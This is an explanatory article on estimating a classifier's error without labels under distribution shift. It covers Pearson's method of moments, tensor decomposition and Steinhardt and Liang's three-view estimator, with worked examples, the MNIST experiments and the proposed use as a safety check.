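# Estimating an AI model's error without labels: the method of moments under distribution shift

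## How agreement between classifiers can reveal their accuracy

Unsupervised risk estimation means estimating how well a fixed prediction model performs on new inputs without having the correct answers. Suppose developers use scans from one hospital to train a model that sorts scans into "tumor" and "no tumor", and a second hospital adopts it. The second hospital has thousands of scans but no confirmed diagnoses yet. Its scanners and patients differ from those at the first, so the accuracy that the developers measured may no longer hold. Researchers call such a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on a distribution shift.

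A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is for a given input and true label. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a distribution of inputs and labels, so with the simplest loss the risk is just the error rate. The word is a statistician's term and has nothing to do with danger from AI. In symbols,

$$R(\theta) = \mathbf{E}[L(\theta; x, y)],$$

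where $\theta$ stands for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true label and $L$ for the loss, and the average runs over the distribution that the model now faces. With labels, anyone could estimate this by averaging the loss over a sample. Here only the $x$'s are available.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016) point out in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* that estimating a model's error without labels is impossible without further assumptions. Unlabeled inputs show which $x$ occur and how often, but they carry no information about the probability of each label given $x$. The same unlabeled scans are compatible with a model that is always right or always wrong. Every method therefore has to assume some link between inputs and labels. A common assumption is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input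 does not. Analysts can then reweight the old labeled data to resemble the new inputs, although Steinhardt and Liang note that this only works for small changes. Another approach doesn't use the old distribution at all and instead assumes that several sources of evidence about the label make errors independently of one another. If that holds, how often they agree determines how accurate they are, and analysts can calculate that accuracy using the method of moments, which is more than a century old.

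### Matching averages

A moment is the expected value of a power or product of random variables, such as a mean, a mean square or the average product of two scores. A statistician using the method of moments writes formulas for several moments in terms of the unknown quantities, sets each equal to the matching average in the data, and solves the equations.

Karl Pearson introduced the method in 1894 to analyze a set of crabs. The zoologist W.F.R. Weldon had measured 1,000 of them at Naples, and the ratio of forehead breadth to body length had a lopsided distribution. Pearson supposed that the sample mixed two groups, each with its own normal (bell-shaped) curve. That leaves five unknowns: the share $\lambda$ of the first group, the two means $\mu$ and $\nu$, and the two standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tau$. The first two of his five equations are

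$$m_1 = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\nu, \qquad m_2 = \lambda(\mu^2+\sigma^2) + (1-\lambda)(\nu^2+\tau^2),$$

with $m_1$ the average measurement and $m_2$ the average square. The other three use the third, fourth and fifth powers. Améndola, Faugère and Sturmfels (2015), in *Moment Varieties of Gaussian Mixtures*, retrace how Pearson boiled the system down to one polynomial equation of degree 9, whose unknown is the product of the two group means measured from the overall mean.

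An equation of degree 9 can have several roots, and Pearson found two candidate solutions. In one, the groups made up 41.45% and 58.55% of the crabs; in the other, 53.28% and 46.72%. Both matched all five moments. Pearson kept the first because it agreed better with the sixth moment, according to McMaster University's *Karl Pearson's crab data*, which reworks the calculation.

He did not need that sixth equation to solve for the unknowns, so he could use it as a check. In 1982 the economist Lars Peter Hansen turned this kind of check into a general theory, the generalized method of moments. When there are more equations than unknowns, sampling noise alone usually prevents any set of values from satisfying all the equations exactly. Hansen's estimator picks the values that minimize the total weighted mismatch, and the remaining mismatch can be used to test the assumptions. If they are true,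 then in large samples and with the right weights, this mismatch follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are surplus equations. A value far out in the tail is therefore evidence that something in the model is wrong. A small mismatch is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because false assumptions can happen to satisfy the surplus equations too. With exactly as many equations as unknowns, some set of values can usually satisfy them all, which leaves no mismatch to test.

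Pearson took the two groups of crabs as evidence of two species, but that conclusion relied on his choice of normal curves. McMaster University also fits a single skewed curve, a Weibull distribution, to the same data. It fits less well than two normal curves, but still acceptably at the 1% significance level. There was also no independent biological evidence of a mixture.

Later users of moments found ways to avoid choosing a shape for the distribution. Maximum likelihood, the main rival method, selects the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, so it needs a formula for the probability of every possible observation. The method of moments needs formulas only for the averages in its equations. If two quantities $U$ and $V$ are independent, then $\mathbf{E}[UV] = \mathbf{E}[U]\,\mathbf{E}[V]$ whatever their distributions, provided the averages exist. An estimator built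 on that equation alone stays valid for skewed or lumpy data, for which a model that assumes a normal distribution would give wrong estimates. Statisticians call a model partially specified if it assumes some features of a distribution and leaves the rest open. When the full specification is correct, maximum likelihood generally gives more precise estimates from the same sample. Steinhardt and Liang trace their use of moments to econometricians, who had worked this way since the 1940s.

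### Three classifiers, two answers

In the simplest case, estimating accuracy from agreement requires only the product rule for independent quantities. Three classifiers each answer $+1$ or $-1$ on the same inputs. Assume that each errs equally often on both classes and that their errors are independent given the label, meaning that among inputs with the same true label, whether one classifier errs doesn't help predict whether another does. To simplify the arithmetic, assume also that the two classes are equally common. Each classifier's average answer is then zero, whatever its accuracy.

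Write $s_i$ for the answer of classifier $i$ and $y$ for the true label, also $+1$ or $-1$. The product $s_i y$ is $+1$ when the classifier is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is

$$a_i = \mathbf{E}[s_i y] = 2 \times \text{accuracy}_i - 1.$$

A perfect classifier has $a = 1$, a coin flip has $a = 0$, and a classifier that is always wrong has $a = -1$. Nobody can compute $a_i$ from unlabeled data, because $y$ appears in it. But $y^2 = 1$, and therefore

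$$\mathbf{E}[s_1 s_2] = \mathbf{E}[(s_1 y)(s_2 y)] = \mathbf{E}[s_1 y]\,\mathbf{E}[s_2 y] = a_1 a_2.$$

The label has dropped out of the left-hand side, which is just the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement.

Now let the true accuracies be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the $a$'s are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. An observer who sees only the answers would find, given enough inputs:

| Pair | Same answer on | Average product |
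|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% of inputs | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% of inputs | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% of inputs | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products gives $a_1^2 a_2 a_3$, and dividing by the third leaves $a_1^2$. Hence

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8,$$

which is an accuracy of 0.9. The same step for the other two gives 0.6 and 0.4, or accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7.

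With only the first two classifiers, the observer would have one equation, $a_1 a_2 = 0.48$, which has infinitely many solutions. For example, the accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, or 1.0 and 0.74. If both classifiers beat chance, the equation implies that each is at least 74% accurate. But the accuracies are not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data does not determine them uniquely.

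The agreement rates of three classifiers don't settle the signs of the $a$'s. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to $a$'s of $-0.8$, $-0.6$ and $-0.4$, and the minus signs cancel in every product, so these classifiers would agree with each other exactly as often as classifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Distinguishing three good classifiers from three that have the labels backwards therefore requires a little outside knowledge. Chen, Sala and Ré (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Weak Supervision*, observe that knowing the sign of one $a_i$ fixes the signs of the others through the products, and that assuming the $a$'s have a positive sum is also enough.

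A worse failure occurs when one of the three classifiers is guessing. If $a_3 = 0$, two of the three products vanish, and the formula for $a_1$ becomes zero divided by zero. The third classifier then contributes nothing, leaving the observer with only two. The estimate becomes unreliable well before $a_3$ reaches zero, because real averages come from finite samples. With 10,000 unlabeled inputs, the estimate of the first classifier's accuracy in the example has a standard error of about 0.008, compared with 0.003 if all 10,000 were labeled. If the third classifier's accuracy drops from 0.7 to 0.55, the standard error rises to roughly 0.03. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves an error bound for a method built on the same formula. The bound contains the factor $1/a_{\min}^5$, where $a_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the size of the $a$'s.

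In the balanced example, three products for three unknowns also leave no surplus equation. A fourth classifier supplies some. There are then six products and four unknowns, and if the assumptions hold, the products must satisfy

$$\mathbf{E}[s_1s_2]\,\mathbf{E}[s_3s_4] = \mathbf{E}[s_1s_3]\,\mathbf{E}[s_2s_4] = \mathbf{E}[s_1s_4]\,\mathbf{E}[s_2s_3],$$

because each side equals $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. A clear violation would show that something is wrong, for instance that two of the classifiers share errors.

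The underlying model dates from 1979, when A.P. Dawid and A.M. Skene used it to estimate the error rates of human observers. They treated the true label as a hidden variable and the observers' reports as independent given that label, and fitted the model by maximum likelihood with the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the error rates. EM is a local search, and Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade (2012), in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models*, list slow convergence and poor local optima among its known drawbacks. The square-root formula needs no search. Researchers use it in weak supervision, where models are trained on labels from several noisy sources, such as hand-written rules or crowd workers. Fu and colleagues solve for three sources at a time, and credit similar earlier work from 2013 and 2014. On tasks with simple dependencies,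 their system learned its parameters 170 times faster on average than previous systems, at the same or better quality.

### More classes, and why pairs are not enough

Real classifiers seldom err equally often on every class. A spam filter may miss a tenth of the spam and wrongly flag one legitimate message in a thousand. If error rates can differ between two classes, two classifiers have four error rates between them, and the share of one class makes five unknowns. Their answers come in four combinations whose frequencies add to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers. With three classifiers there are seven unknowns, and the eight combinations of answers provide seven independent numbers. The averages of the classifiers' answers and of their pairwise products provide only six of these, so the observer must also use how often all three give a particular combination.

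Anandkumar and colleagues give an example in which agreement between pairs of classifiers is not enough to determine their accuracy. They adapt it from Joseph Chang's 1996 work on evolutionary trees and state it for topics and words, but it also applies to classifiers. Suppose three classifiers have identical error rates. In the first case, the two classes are equally common and each classifier is right 75% of the time on both. In the second, 70.6% of inputs belong to class 1, where each classifier is right 66.1% of the time, and the rest belong to class 2, where each is right 88.7% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75% in the first case and about 72.8% in the second. Yet in both cases, any two classifiers both answer "1" on 31.25% of inputs and both answer "2" on another 31.25%. No amount of data on pairs can therefore distinguish the two cases, but data on triples can, because all three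 classifiers answer "1" on 21.9% of inputs in the first case and 20.5% in the second.

The general reason is a fact about matrices. Call each source of evidence a view, and let view $v$ produce a list of $k$ scores, one for each class. (An ordinary classifier scores 1 for the class it picks and 0 for the others.) Collect the average scores in a matrix $M_v$, with one column for each true class, and let $\pi_j$ be the share of class $j$. If the views are independent given the label, the table of average products of the scores of views 1 and 2 is

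$$P_{12} = M_1\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,M_2^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(\pi)$ is the matrix with the class shares down its diagonal. The observer knows $P_{12}$ and wants the factors. But a matrix product $AB$ also equals $(AQ)(Q^{-1}B)$ for any invertible $Q$, so there are many ways to factor the table. Requiring that the entries be legitimate probabilities rules out some choices of $Q$. Chang's example shows that it need not rule out all of them.

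Three views give a three-way table, or tensor, with the entries

$$T_{abc} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\,(M_1)_{aj}\,(M_2)_{bj}\,(M_3)_{cj}.$$

Writing $T$ as such a sum of simple products, one for each class, is called tensor decomposition, and unlike the factoring of a matrix it has in general only one answer, up to the order of the classes. To see why, pick any list of weights $\eta$ and use them to add up the layers of the table along the third view. This flattens it into an ordinary matrix $T(\eta)$. When the $M_v$ are square and invertible, a line of algebra gives

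$$T(\eta)\,P_{12}^{-1} = M_1\,\mathrm{diag}(M_3^\top \eta)\,M_1^{-1}.$$

The observer can compute everything on the left from unlabeled data. The right-hand side is an eigendecomposition, in which the columns of $M_1$ are the eigenvectors of the matrix on the left and the third view's weighted average scores for each class are its eigenvalues. If those eigenvalues all differ, which a random $\eta$ practically guarantees, the eigenvectors are unique up to their length. The third view thus removes the arbitrary $Q$, because its weighted average scores differ between classes. The observer can then compute the entries of $M_3$ from the eigenvalues for several choices of $\eta$, and recover the other matrices at their proper scale by exchanging the roles of the views.

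For this result, Anandkumar and colleagues require that every class have positive probability and that each $M_v$ have rank $k$, so that no class's column of average scores is a weighted combination of the other classes' columns. In the two-class example with equal error rates, the determinant of $M_v$ is $a_v$, so the rank condition requires only that no classifier is guessing. With more classes the condition is stricter, and a view that cannot tell cats from dogs fails it even if it recognizes every other animal perfectly.

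Pearson doubted, with reason, that anyone could extend his method past two groups in practice. Methods like his typically need higher-order moments as the number of groups grows, and averages of high powers are very noisy. With three views, moments up to third order are enough however many classes there are. Anandkumar and colleagues also assume nothing about the distribution of each view beyond its average within each class, which rules out maximum likelihood but leaves the moment equations valid. The scores do not have to be zeros and ones either, and Steinhardt and Liang used this to estimate continuous losses.

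## Steinhardt and Liang's estimator, step by step

An error rate counts every wrong answer the same, however confident the model was, but the log loss also depends on the model's confidence. If a model gives the true class a probability of $p$, its log loss on that input is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.1 for $p = 0.9$, 0.7 for $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.01$. Two models that make the same mistakes can therefore have very different log losses. Developers usually train classifiers on a loss like this one because it changes smoothly as they adjust the model's parameters.

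Before 2016, researchers who estimated risk without labels mostly dealt with right-or-wrong errors. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, posed the general problem and solved it by maximum likelihood, assuming that the analyst knows how common each class is. That knowledge can replace extra views. Suppose 75% of inputs belong to class 1, and a single classifier that is equally accurate on both classes answers "2" on 37.5% of inputs. Its accuracy must then be 75%. But class frequencies may change when a model moves to a new hospital, and the method fails if the classes are equally common, since such a classifier answers "2" half the time whatever its accuracy. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, used the covariances and three-way products of several classifiers' answers,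 but they too estimated only accuracies.

The one exception was Balasubramanian, Donmez and Lebanon (2011), who estimated log loss and other continuous losses for two-class linear models in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning II*. They assumed that the model's scores follow a normal curve within each class, so that the scores overall form Pearson's mixture of two normal curves. They also assumed that the analyst knows the class frequencies, or at least which class is more common. A linear score is a sum of many small contributions, so a normal curve is often a fair approximation. Their histograms for text, digits and faces support this, though less well for models that use only a few features. If the scores within a class don't follow a normal curve, the estimated loss can be wrong.

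Continuous losses are harder because scores carry more information than answers. A $k \times k$ table of probabilities completely describes how a classifier's answers depend on the true class, but no finite table can do this for a list of $k$ real-valued scores. Estimating the distribution of those scores without assuming its shape requires a sample size that grows exponentially with $k$. Steinhardt and Liang avoid this problem by choosing losses for which they need to estimate only the average scores within each class.

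### The three-view assumption

Their assumption has two parts. Under the new distribution, the input $x$ must split into three views $x_1, x_2, x_3$ that are conditionally independent given the label $y$. The loss must also split:

$$L(\theta; x, y) = A(\theta; x) - f_1(\theta; x_1, y) - f_2(\theta; x_2, y) - f_3(\theta; x_3, y).$$

Here $f_v(\theta; x_v, i)$ is the score for class $i$ based on view $v$, and it is high when the view supports that class. The term $A$ can be any function of the whole input that doesn't involve the label.

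A common kind of neural classifier fits this form. Take three networks, each of which receives one view and produces a score for every class. Add up the three scores for each class and turn the totals into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The log loss is then

$$L = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp\Big(\sum_{v} f_v(\theta; x_v, i)\Big) - \sum_{v} f_v(\theta; x_v, y).$$

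The first term mixes all three views in a complicated way, but it can serve as $A$ because it does not contain $y$. Each network can be arbitrarily nonlinear, provided that the views are combined only in the final addition.

The ordinary logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$ with $y = \pm 1$ and a linear score $s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3$, meets the condition because it equals $\ln(e^{s/2}+e^{-s/2}) - ys/2$, which has the required form. One conference reviewer of Steinhardt and Liang's paper mistakenly thought the condition ruled this loss out. The standard hinge loss, used in support vector machines, does not meet the condition, so Steinhardt and Liang replace it with a sum of three hinge losses, one for each view.

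The estimator also doesn't work for the combined model's error rate, because the predicted class depends on all three scores at once. But an estimate of the log loss still gives an upper bound. Whenever the model ranks a wrong class first, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the average log loss divided by $\ln 2$.

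It is enough for the scores $f_v$ to be independent given the label, even if the raw inputs are not. An analyst with more than three views can merge them into three. The assumption does not require the model to be good or the new distribution to resemble the old one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems that Steinhardt co-wrote, points out that risk estimation may succeed even where accurate prediction is impossible, since the correct estimate of the risk is then a large number.

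### From unlabeled scores to a risk

Steinhardt and Liang call the matrix $M_v$ of a view's average scores its conditional risk matrix. Its entries are

$$(M_v)_{ij} = \mathbf{E}[f_v(\theta; x_v, i) \mid y = j].$$

With $\pi_j$ again the share of class $j$, the average score that view $v$ gives to the true class is $\sum_j \pi_j (M_v)_{jj}$, and the risk follows by averaging the loss:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbf{E}[A(\theta; x)] - \sum_{v=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, (M_v)_{jj}.$$

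Anyone can estimate $\mathbf{E}[A]$ from unlabeled inputs. What remains is to find $M_v$ and $\pi$, and that is a job for moments. The formulas for $P_{12}$ and the three-way table $T$ hold for these scores too, because they rely only on independence given the label. The first moments add one more equation. If $h_v$ is the list of $k$ scores from view $v$, and $\pi$ the list of class shares, then

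$$\mathbf{E}[h_v] = M_v\,\pi.$$

The left-hand sides of all these equations involve no labels. The estimation procedure, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has four steps:

1. Replace each left-hand side with its average over the unlabeled sample.
2. Solve for the matrices $M_v$ and the shares $\pi$ by tensor decomposition, which has a unique solution up to the order of the classes.
3. Match each recovered column to a class, choosing the one-to-one matching that gives the largest value of $\sum_j \pi_j \sum_v (M_v)_{jj}$.
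4. Subtract that value from the sample average of $A$.

Trying every matching in step 3 is impractical for large $k$, since even ten classes give 3.6 million possibilities. The standard algorithm for assigning workers to jobs finds the best matching in time proportional to $k^3$.

A two-class case shows the arithmetic. Let the classes be equally common, and let each view give a score of 1 to one class and 0 to the other, favoring the true class 80% of the time. An observer who doesn't know any of this finds that all three views favor class 1 on 26% of inputs and class 2 on another 26%, and that each of the six mixed patterns occurs on 8%. The table of average products for views 1 and 2, and the same table restricted to inputs where view 3 favors class 1 (which amounts to the weights $\eta = (1, 0)$), are

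$$P_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.34 & 0.16 \\ 0.16 & 0.34 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T(\eta) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.26 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then

$$T(\eta)\, P_{12}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & -0.16 \\ 0.16 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvectors are proportional to $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$. Those are the columns of $M_1$, which here must add up to one. The other two views give the same matrix, and the first-moment equation gives $\pi = (0.5, 0.5)$.

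The label-free term is $\ln(e^3+1) = 3.049$ when the views agree and $\ln(e^2+e) = 2.313$ when they don't, and it averages 2.696. With the columns matched in the natural order, the average score of the true class is 0.8 in each view. The estimated risk is $2.696 - 3 \times 0.8 = 0.296$, exactly the log loss the observer would measure with labels.

The combined model in this example is wrong on 10.4% of inputs. Tripling every score would leave its predictions unchanged but raise its log loss to 0.383, because the model would assign too much probability to its wrong predictions. The same four steps would detect this increase in log loss.

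### Optimistic risk

The matching in step 3 involves a guess, because the moment equations determine the columns of $M_v$ but not their order. Steinhardt and Liang describe a model that learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. At test time, the two labels are swapped and nothing else changes. Every answer that used to be correct is now wrong, but no method could detect this because the unlabeled images are the same as before.

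Algorithm 1 settles the order by choosing the one that makes the model look best. Its output is an estimate of what Steinhardt and Liang call the optimistic risk,

$$\tilde{R}(\theta) = \min_{\sigma} \mathbf{E}[L(\theta; x, \sigma(y))],$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all ways of relabeling the classes. Suppose that each view in the two-class example favored the true class only 20% of the time. The observer would see the same patterns with the same frequencies and arrive at 0.296 again, but the true log loss would be 2.096. With more classes, the swap can affect just two of them. A model that calls every 4 a 9 and every 9 a 4, but recognizes the other digits, would receive an excellent estimate.

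The optimistic risk equals the true risk exactly when no relabeling lowers the risk. A sufficient condition is that, among inputs of each true class $j$, the model's average loss against label $j is no higher than against any other label. The model can still make many errors on individual inputs, even large ones, because the condition only concerns averages. But the condition involves the true labels, so it cannot be confirmed from unlabeled data. If it fails, the optimistic risk can be too low but never too high, and an underestimate is the more dangerous error when deciding whether to trust a model.

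### How much data the estimator needs

Steinhardt and Liang's Theorem 1 gives a sample size that is enough to recover the matrices $M_v$ and the shares $\pi$ to within an error $\epsilon$, up to the order of the classes, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \mathrm{poly}\big(k,\ \pi_{\min}^{-1},\ \lambda^{-1},\ \tau\big) \cdot \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as much data, as it does for an ordinary average. "Poly" stands for a polynomial that the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem relies on a result by Anandkumar and colleagues, whose bound implies at least the tenth power of $k$. In the preprint, Steinhardt and Liang describe the growth in practice as roughly cubic. The theorem therefore guarantees that the required sample grows only polynomially, but it is of little use for choosing a sample size.

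The quantity $\pi_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class. If one input in a thousand belongs to it, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten examples, too few to estimate that class's column of average scores accurately. The quantity $\tau$ is the expected sum of the squared scores over all views and classes. It tracks the variance of the loss, and averages converge more slowly when the numbers vary widely.

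The remaining quantity, $\lambda$, is the smallest singular value among the three matrices $M_v$, and measures how well the worst view separates the classes. In the two-class example $\lambda$ is 0.6, and it would be 0.1 if the views were right only 55% of the time. If a view's scores have nothing to do with the label, all the columns of its matrix are equal, so $\lambda$ is zero and no amount of data is enough. (The paper says "rows" instead of "columns", which doesn't fit its own definition.)

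The choice of scores also matters. In the logistic loss above, the natural scores for the two classes are $s_v/2$ and $-s_v/2$. These always sum to zero, so $\lambda$ is zero even for an informative view. Adding 1 to every score fixes this without changing the loss, because $A$ also rises by 1.

The number of model parameters, $d$, does not appear in the bound because the model is fixed and the estimator uses only the $k$ scores from each view. Estimating a large network's error therefore takes no more unlabeled inputs than estimating the error of a small one whose scores behave the same way.

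### Other losses and sequences

A loss may also be a product over views. The exponential loss, used in boosting, is $\exp(-\sum_v s_v)$, where $s_v$ is now view $v$'s score for the true class. Setting $f_v = \exp(-s_v)$ turns it into $f_1 f_2 f_3$, and independence given the label gives

$$R(\theta) = \sum_j \pi_j \prod_{v=1}^{3} (M_v)_{jj}.$$

The observer could also recover sums of such products, including the error rate of a majority vote among three classifiers, which is 10.4% in the two-class example.

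Sequences need more work, because the number of possible label sequences grows exponentially with length. In tagging the words of a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on, each label depends on its neighbors. Steinhardt and Liang assume that the data follow a hidden Markov model, in which each label depends only on the previous one and each input only on its own label. They evaluate a conditional random field, a model that scores neighboring labels together. Its log loss breaks up into local terms:

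$$-\ln p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \ln p(y_{t-1}, y_t \mid x) + \sum_{t=2}^{T-1} \ln p(y_t \mid x).$$

For a single label $y_t$, the earlier inputs, the current input and the later inputs are the three views. For a pair of labels, the two inputs at those positions are the middle view. The first and last labels lack inputs on one side, so the method estimates the risk only for the labels between them.

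Steinhardt and Liang apply Theorem 1 to the pairs, but it does not quite cover them. The earlier inputs depend on a pair only through its first label, so all pairs with the same first label have the same column in $M_1$, and $\lambda$ is zero. An analyst can get around this by first solving the single-label problems, which give the average scores for the earlier and later inputs. The pair equations are then linear in the remaining unknowns. The sample also has to consist of many independent sequences, as another reviewer pointed out, whereas users of hidden Markov models often have only one long sequence.

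### Training on the estimated risk

An analyst who can estimate a model's risk without labels can also search for a model with lower risk. The unknown order of the classes is a greater obstacle in this search, because a learner that has found $k$ groups must still match them to the classes. Steinhardt and Liang therefore start from a seed model $\theta_0$ whose optimistic and true risks are equal. The seed model can be mediocre, and a few labeled examples or training data from a related domain may be enough to produce it.

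For logistic regression, each score is a weighted sum of features, $f_v = \theta^\top \phi_v(x_v, y)$, and the risk becomes

$$R(\theta) = \mathbf{E}[A(\theta; x)] - \theta^\top \bar\phi, \qquad \bar\phi = \sum_{v=1}^{3} \mathbf{E}[\phi_v(x_v, y)].$$

The labels enter only through $\bar\phi$, a list of $d$ averages that does not depend on $\theta$. The analyst can estimate it once, by adding the features to the seed model's scores and decomposing the larger tensor. The scores fix the order of the classes for the features too. With the estimate $\hat\phi$ in hand, the rest is a convex problem, which has no misleading local optima:

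$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|_2 \le \rho}\ \mathbf{E}[A(\theta; x)] - \theta^\top \hat\phi.$$

The limit $\rho$ on the length of $\theta$ limits the effect of errors in $\hat\phi$. If $\hat\phi$ is within $\epsilon$ of $\bar\phi$, the estimated risk of any allowed $\theta$ is off by at most $\epsilon\rho$. At worst, the estimate is too low by $\epsilon\rho$ for the chosen model $\hat\theta$ and too high by $\epsilon\rho$ for the best allowed model, so the risk of $\hat\theta$ exceeds the lowest possible risk within the limit by at most $2\epsilon\rho$.

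Theorem 2 implies that learning takes more data than evaluation, since estimating $\bar\phi$ to a given accuracy typically requires about $d$ times as many unlabeled inputs as estimating the risk of one fixed model. The same ratio holds when labels are available. The theorem also requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than the gap between the seed model's risk and its risk under the next-best relabeling, so learning needs more data when the seed barely distinguishes two classes. For models whose scores are not linear in $\theta$, the label-dependent averages change during training. The analyst then has to re-estimate the gradient of the risk at every step, each time together with the seed model's risk matrices to keep the classes in the same order.

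## The digit-image test and the proposed use as a safety check

Steinhardt and Liang tested both uses of their method, estimating a risk and training on the estimate, on images built from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. One pen stroke runs through many neighboring pixels, so an ordinary MNIST image does not split into independent views. They therefore built each new image by picking a class, such as 7, drawing three sevens at random and interleaving them, taking every third pixel from each. Because the three sevens were drawn separately, the pixels of one give no information about the pixels of the others beyond their shared class, so the three-view assumption holds by construction.

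To create a distribution shift, they dimmed each pixel $p$ by

$$\exp\big(a\,(\lVert p-p_0\rVert_2-0.4)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is the center of the image and distances are on a scale with a maximum of 1. At $a=0$ nothing changes. At $a=5$ the factor at a corner is about 150 times the factor at the center, and at $a=10$ it is about 22,000 times. Because the factor depends only on a pixel's position, the views stay independent at every value of $a$.

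They trained a classifier on 10,000 images with $a=0$, then used 10,000 test images to estimate its risk at values of $a$ between 0 and 10. After the tensor decomposition, they refined the solution with a local search that minimizes a weighted sum of squared mismatches in the moment equations, much as Hansen's estimator does.

The test compared the method of moments with two simpler estimates. The validation error is the model's error on held-out labeled images from the training distribution. It is a sound estimate if nothing has shifted, but it doesn't change when the test images do. Predictive entropy is the average of $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$ over the test images, where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. It equals the expected log loss if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. If a two-class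 model always gives one class a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.33. If the class it favors is correct only 60% of the time, the log loss is 0.98, but the entropy is still 0.33.

Steinhardt and Liang report their results as curves. The tensor decomposition alone estimated the risk accurately across the range of distortions, and the local search improved the estimates slightly. The vertical axis of their plot ends at 1.0, while uniform guessing among ten digits has a log loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so the model seems to have done much better than guessing even under the strongest dimming.

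In the second experiment, Steinhardt and Liang used a model trained at $a=0$ as the seed and adapted it to unlabeled images at other values of $a$, with the limit $\rho$ set to 10. For large $a$, the adapted model did far better than the unchanged seed and nearly as well as an "oracle" trained on the same distribution as the test images. For small $a$, it did worse than the seed. They suspect that the sample was too small, which is plausible because their error bound allows an excess risk of up to $20\epsilon$ at this $\rho$. When the images have hardly changed, the seed is already close to the best model, so estimation error can outweigh the gain from adapting.

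To check that a seed needs few labels, Steinhardt and Liang repeated the experiment with 300 labeled images. The method generally worked, but the results varied more, and sometimes the tensor decomposition gave a bad starting point. In those cases they trained another seed with a smaller step size. They do not explain how they recognized a bad start, which matters because an analyst without test labels can't compare the outcome with the truth.

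These experiments confirm that the algorithm works on a realistic amount of data when its central assumption is true. They don't show how often real data satisfy the assumption, or how large the error is when they don't. One reviewer of Steinhardt and Liang's paper called the experiments "a little underwhelming" and asked for more than one dataset and a test of robustness. The reviewer also noted that there were no experiments on sequences or other losses, which take up much of the paper. The published version still includes only the digit experiments.

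### The case for a safety check

Interest in such an estimator came partly from worries about silent failure. A classifier returns an answer for every input, and the answer may not show that conditions have changed. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, an essay of June 2015, Steinhardt argued that machine learning did not yet meet the ordinary safety standards of engineering, such as those for bridges. He gave the example of a program for recognizing names in text, whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same. He wrote that researchers knew of few practically relevant conditions under which a model trained in one situation would work in another. He also called for research on recovering indirectly observed quantities with guarantees, under well-understood assumptions. He was thinking of learning human values,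 but the method of moments offers such a guarantee for risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported the work with a grant. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, gives the recommended amount as $255,160 and the title as "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". Liang proposed to train models that perform well across a family of distributions, to use moment-based algorithms to infer hidden structure, and to detect at run time when the assumptions behind either approach fail, so that the system can switch to a fallback. The project's listed publications include the 2016 paper.

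Steinhardt and Liang describe their result as a step toward machine learning "with contracts", a challenge that the researcher Léon Bottou posed in 2015. In software, a contract states what a component guarantees when its inputs meet certain conditions. For example, a binary search will find an item if the list is sorted. The usual contract in machine learning is that the test error will be close to the training error if the two distributions are similar. Theorem 1 instead guarantees that the estimated error will be close to the true error if the new data satisfy the three-view assumption. On his Stanford home page, Steinhardt described the aim as letting users reason about a model without worrying about details such as its training set.

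*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says a model should often perform well on new data and should be one that "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a human. Steinhardt and his co-authors object to basing such a check on covariate shift, because nobody can test that assumption without labels and the check could fail silently. They consider assumptions such as conditional independence more testable. In the digit experiment, for instance, ten classes give 1,330 moment equations for about 310 unknowns, so a large remaining mismatch would be a warning. Steinhardt and Liang did not report such a test. Passing it would not be conclusive, because the equations would fit equally well if the views were independent given some other ten-valued property, such as which of ten people wrote the digit.

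The estimate also describes the model's error over a whole distribution, so it would not identify which scans the model got wrong. A hospital would have to collect thousands of scans before it could compute the estimate. A high estimate could justify withdrawing the model or sending its cases to a radiologist, but only after the model had processed many patients' scans.

### When the model fails badly

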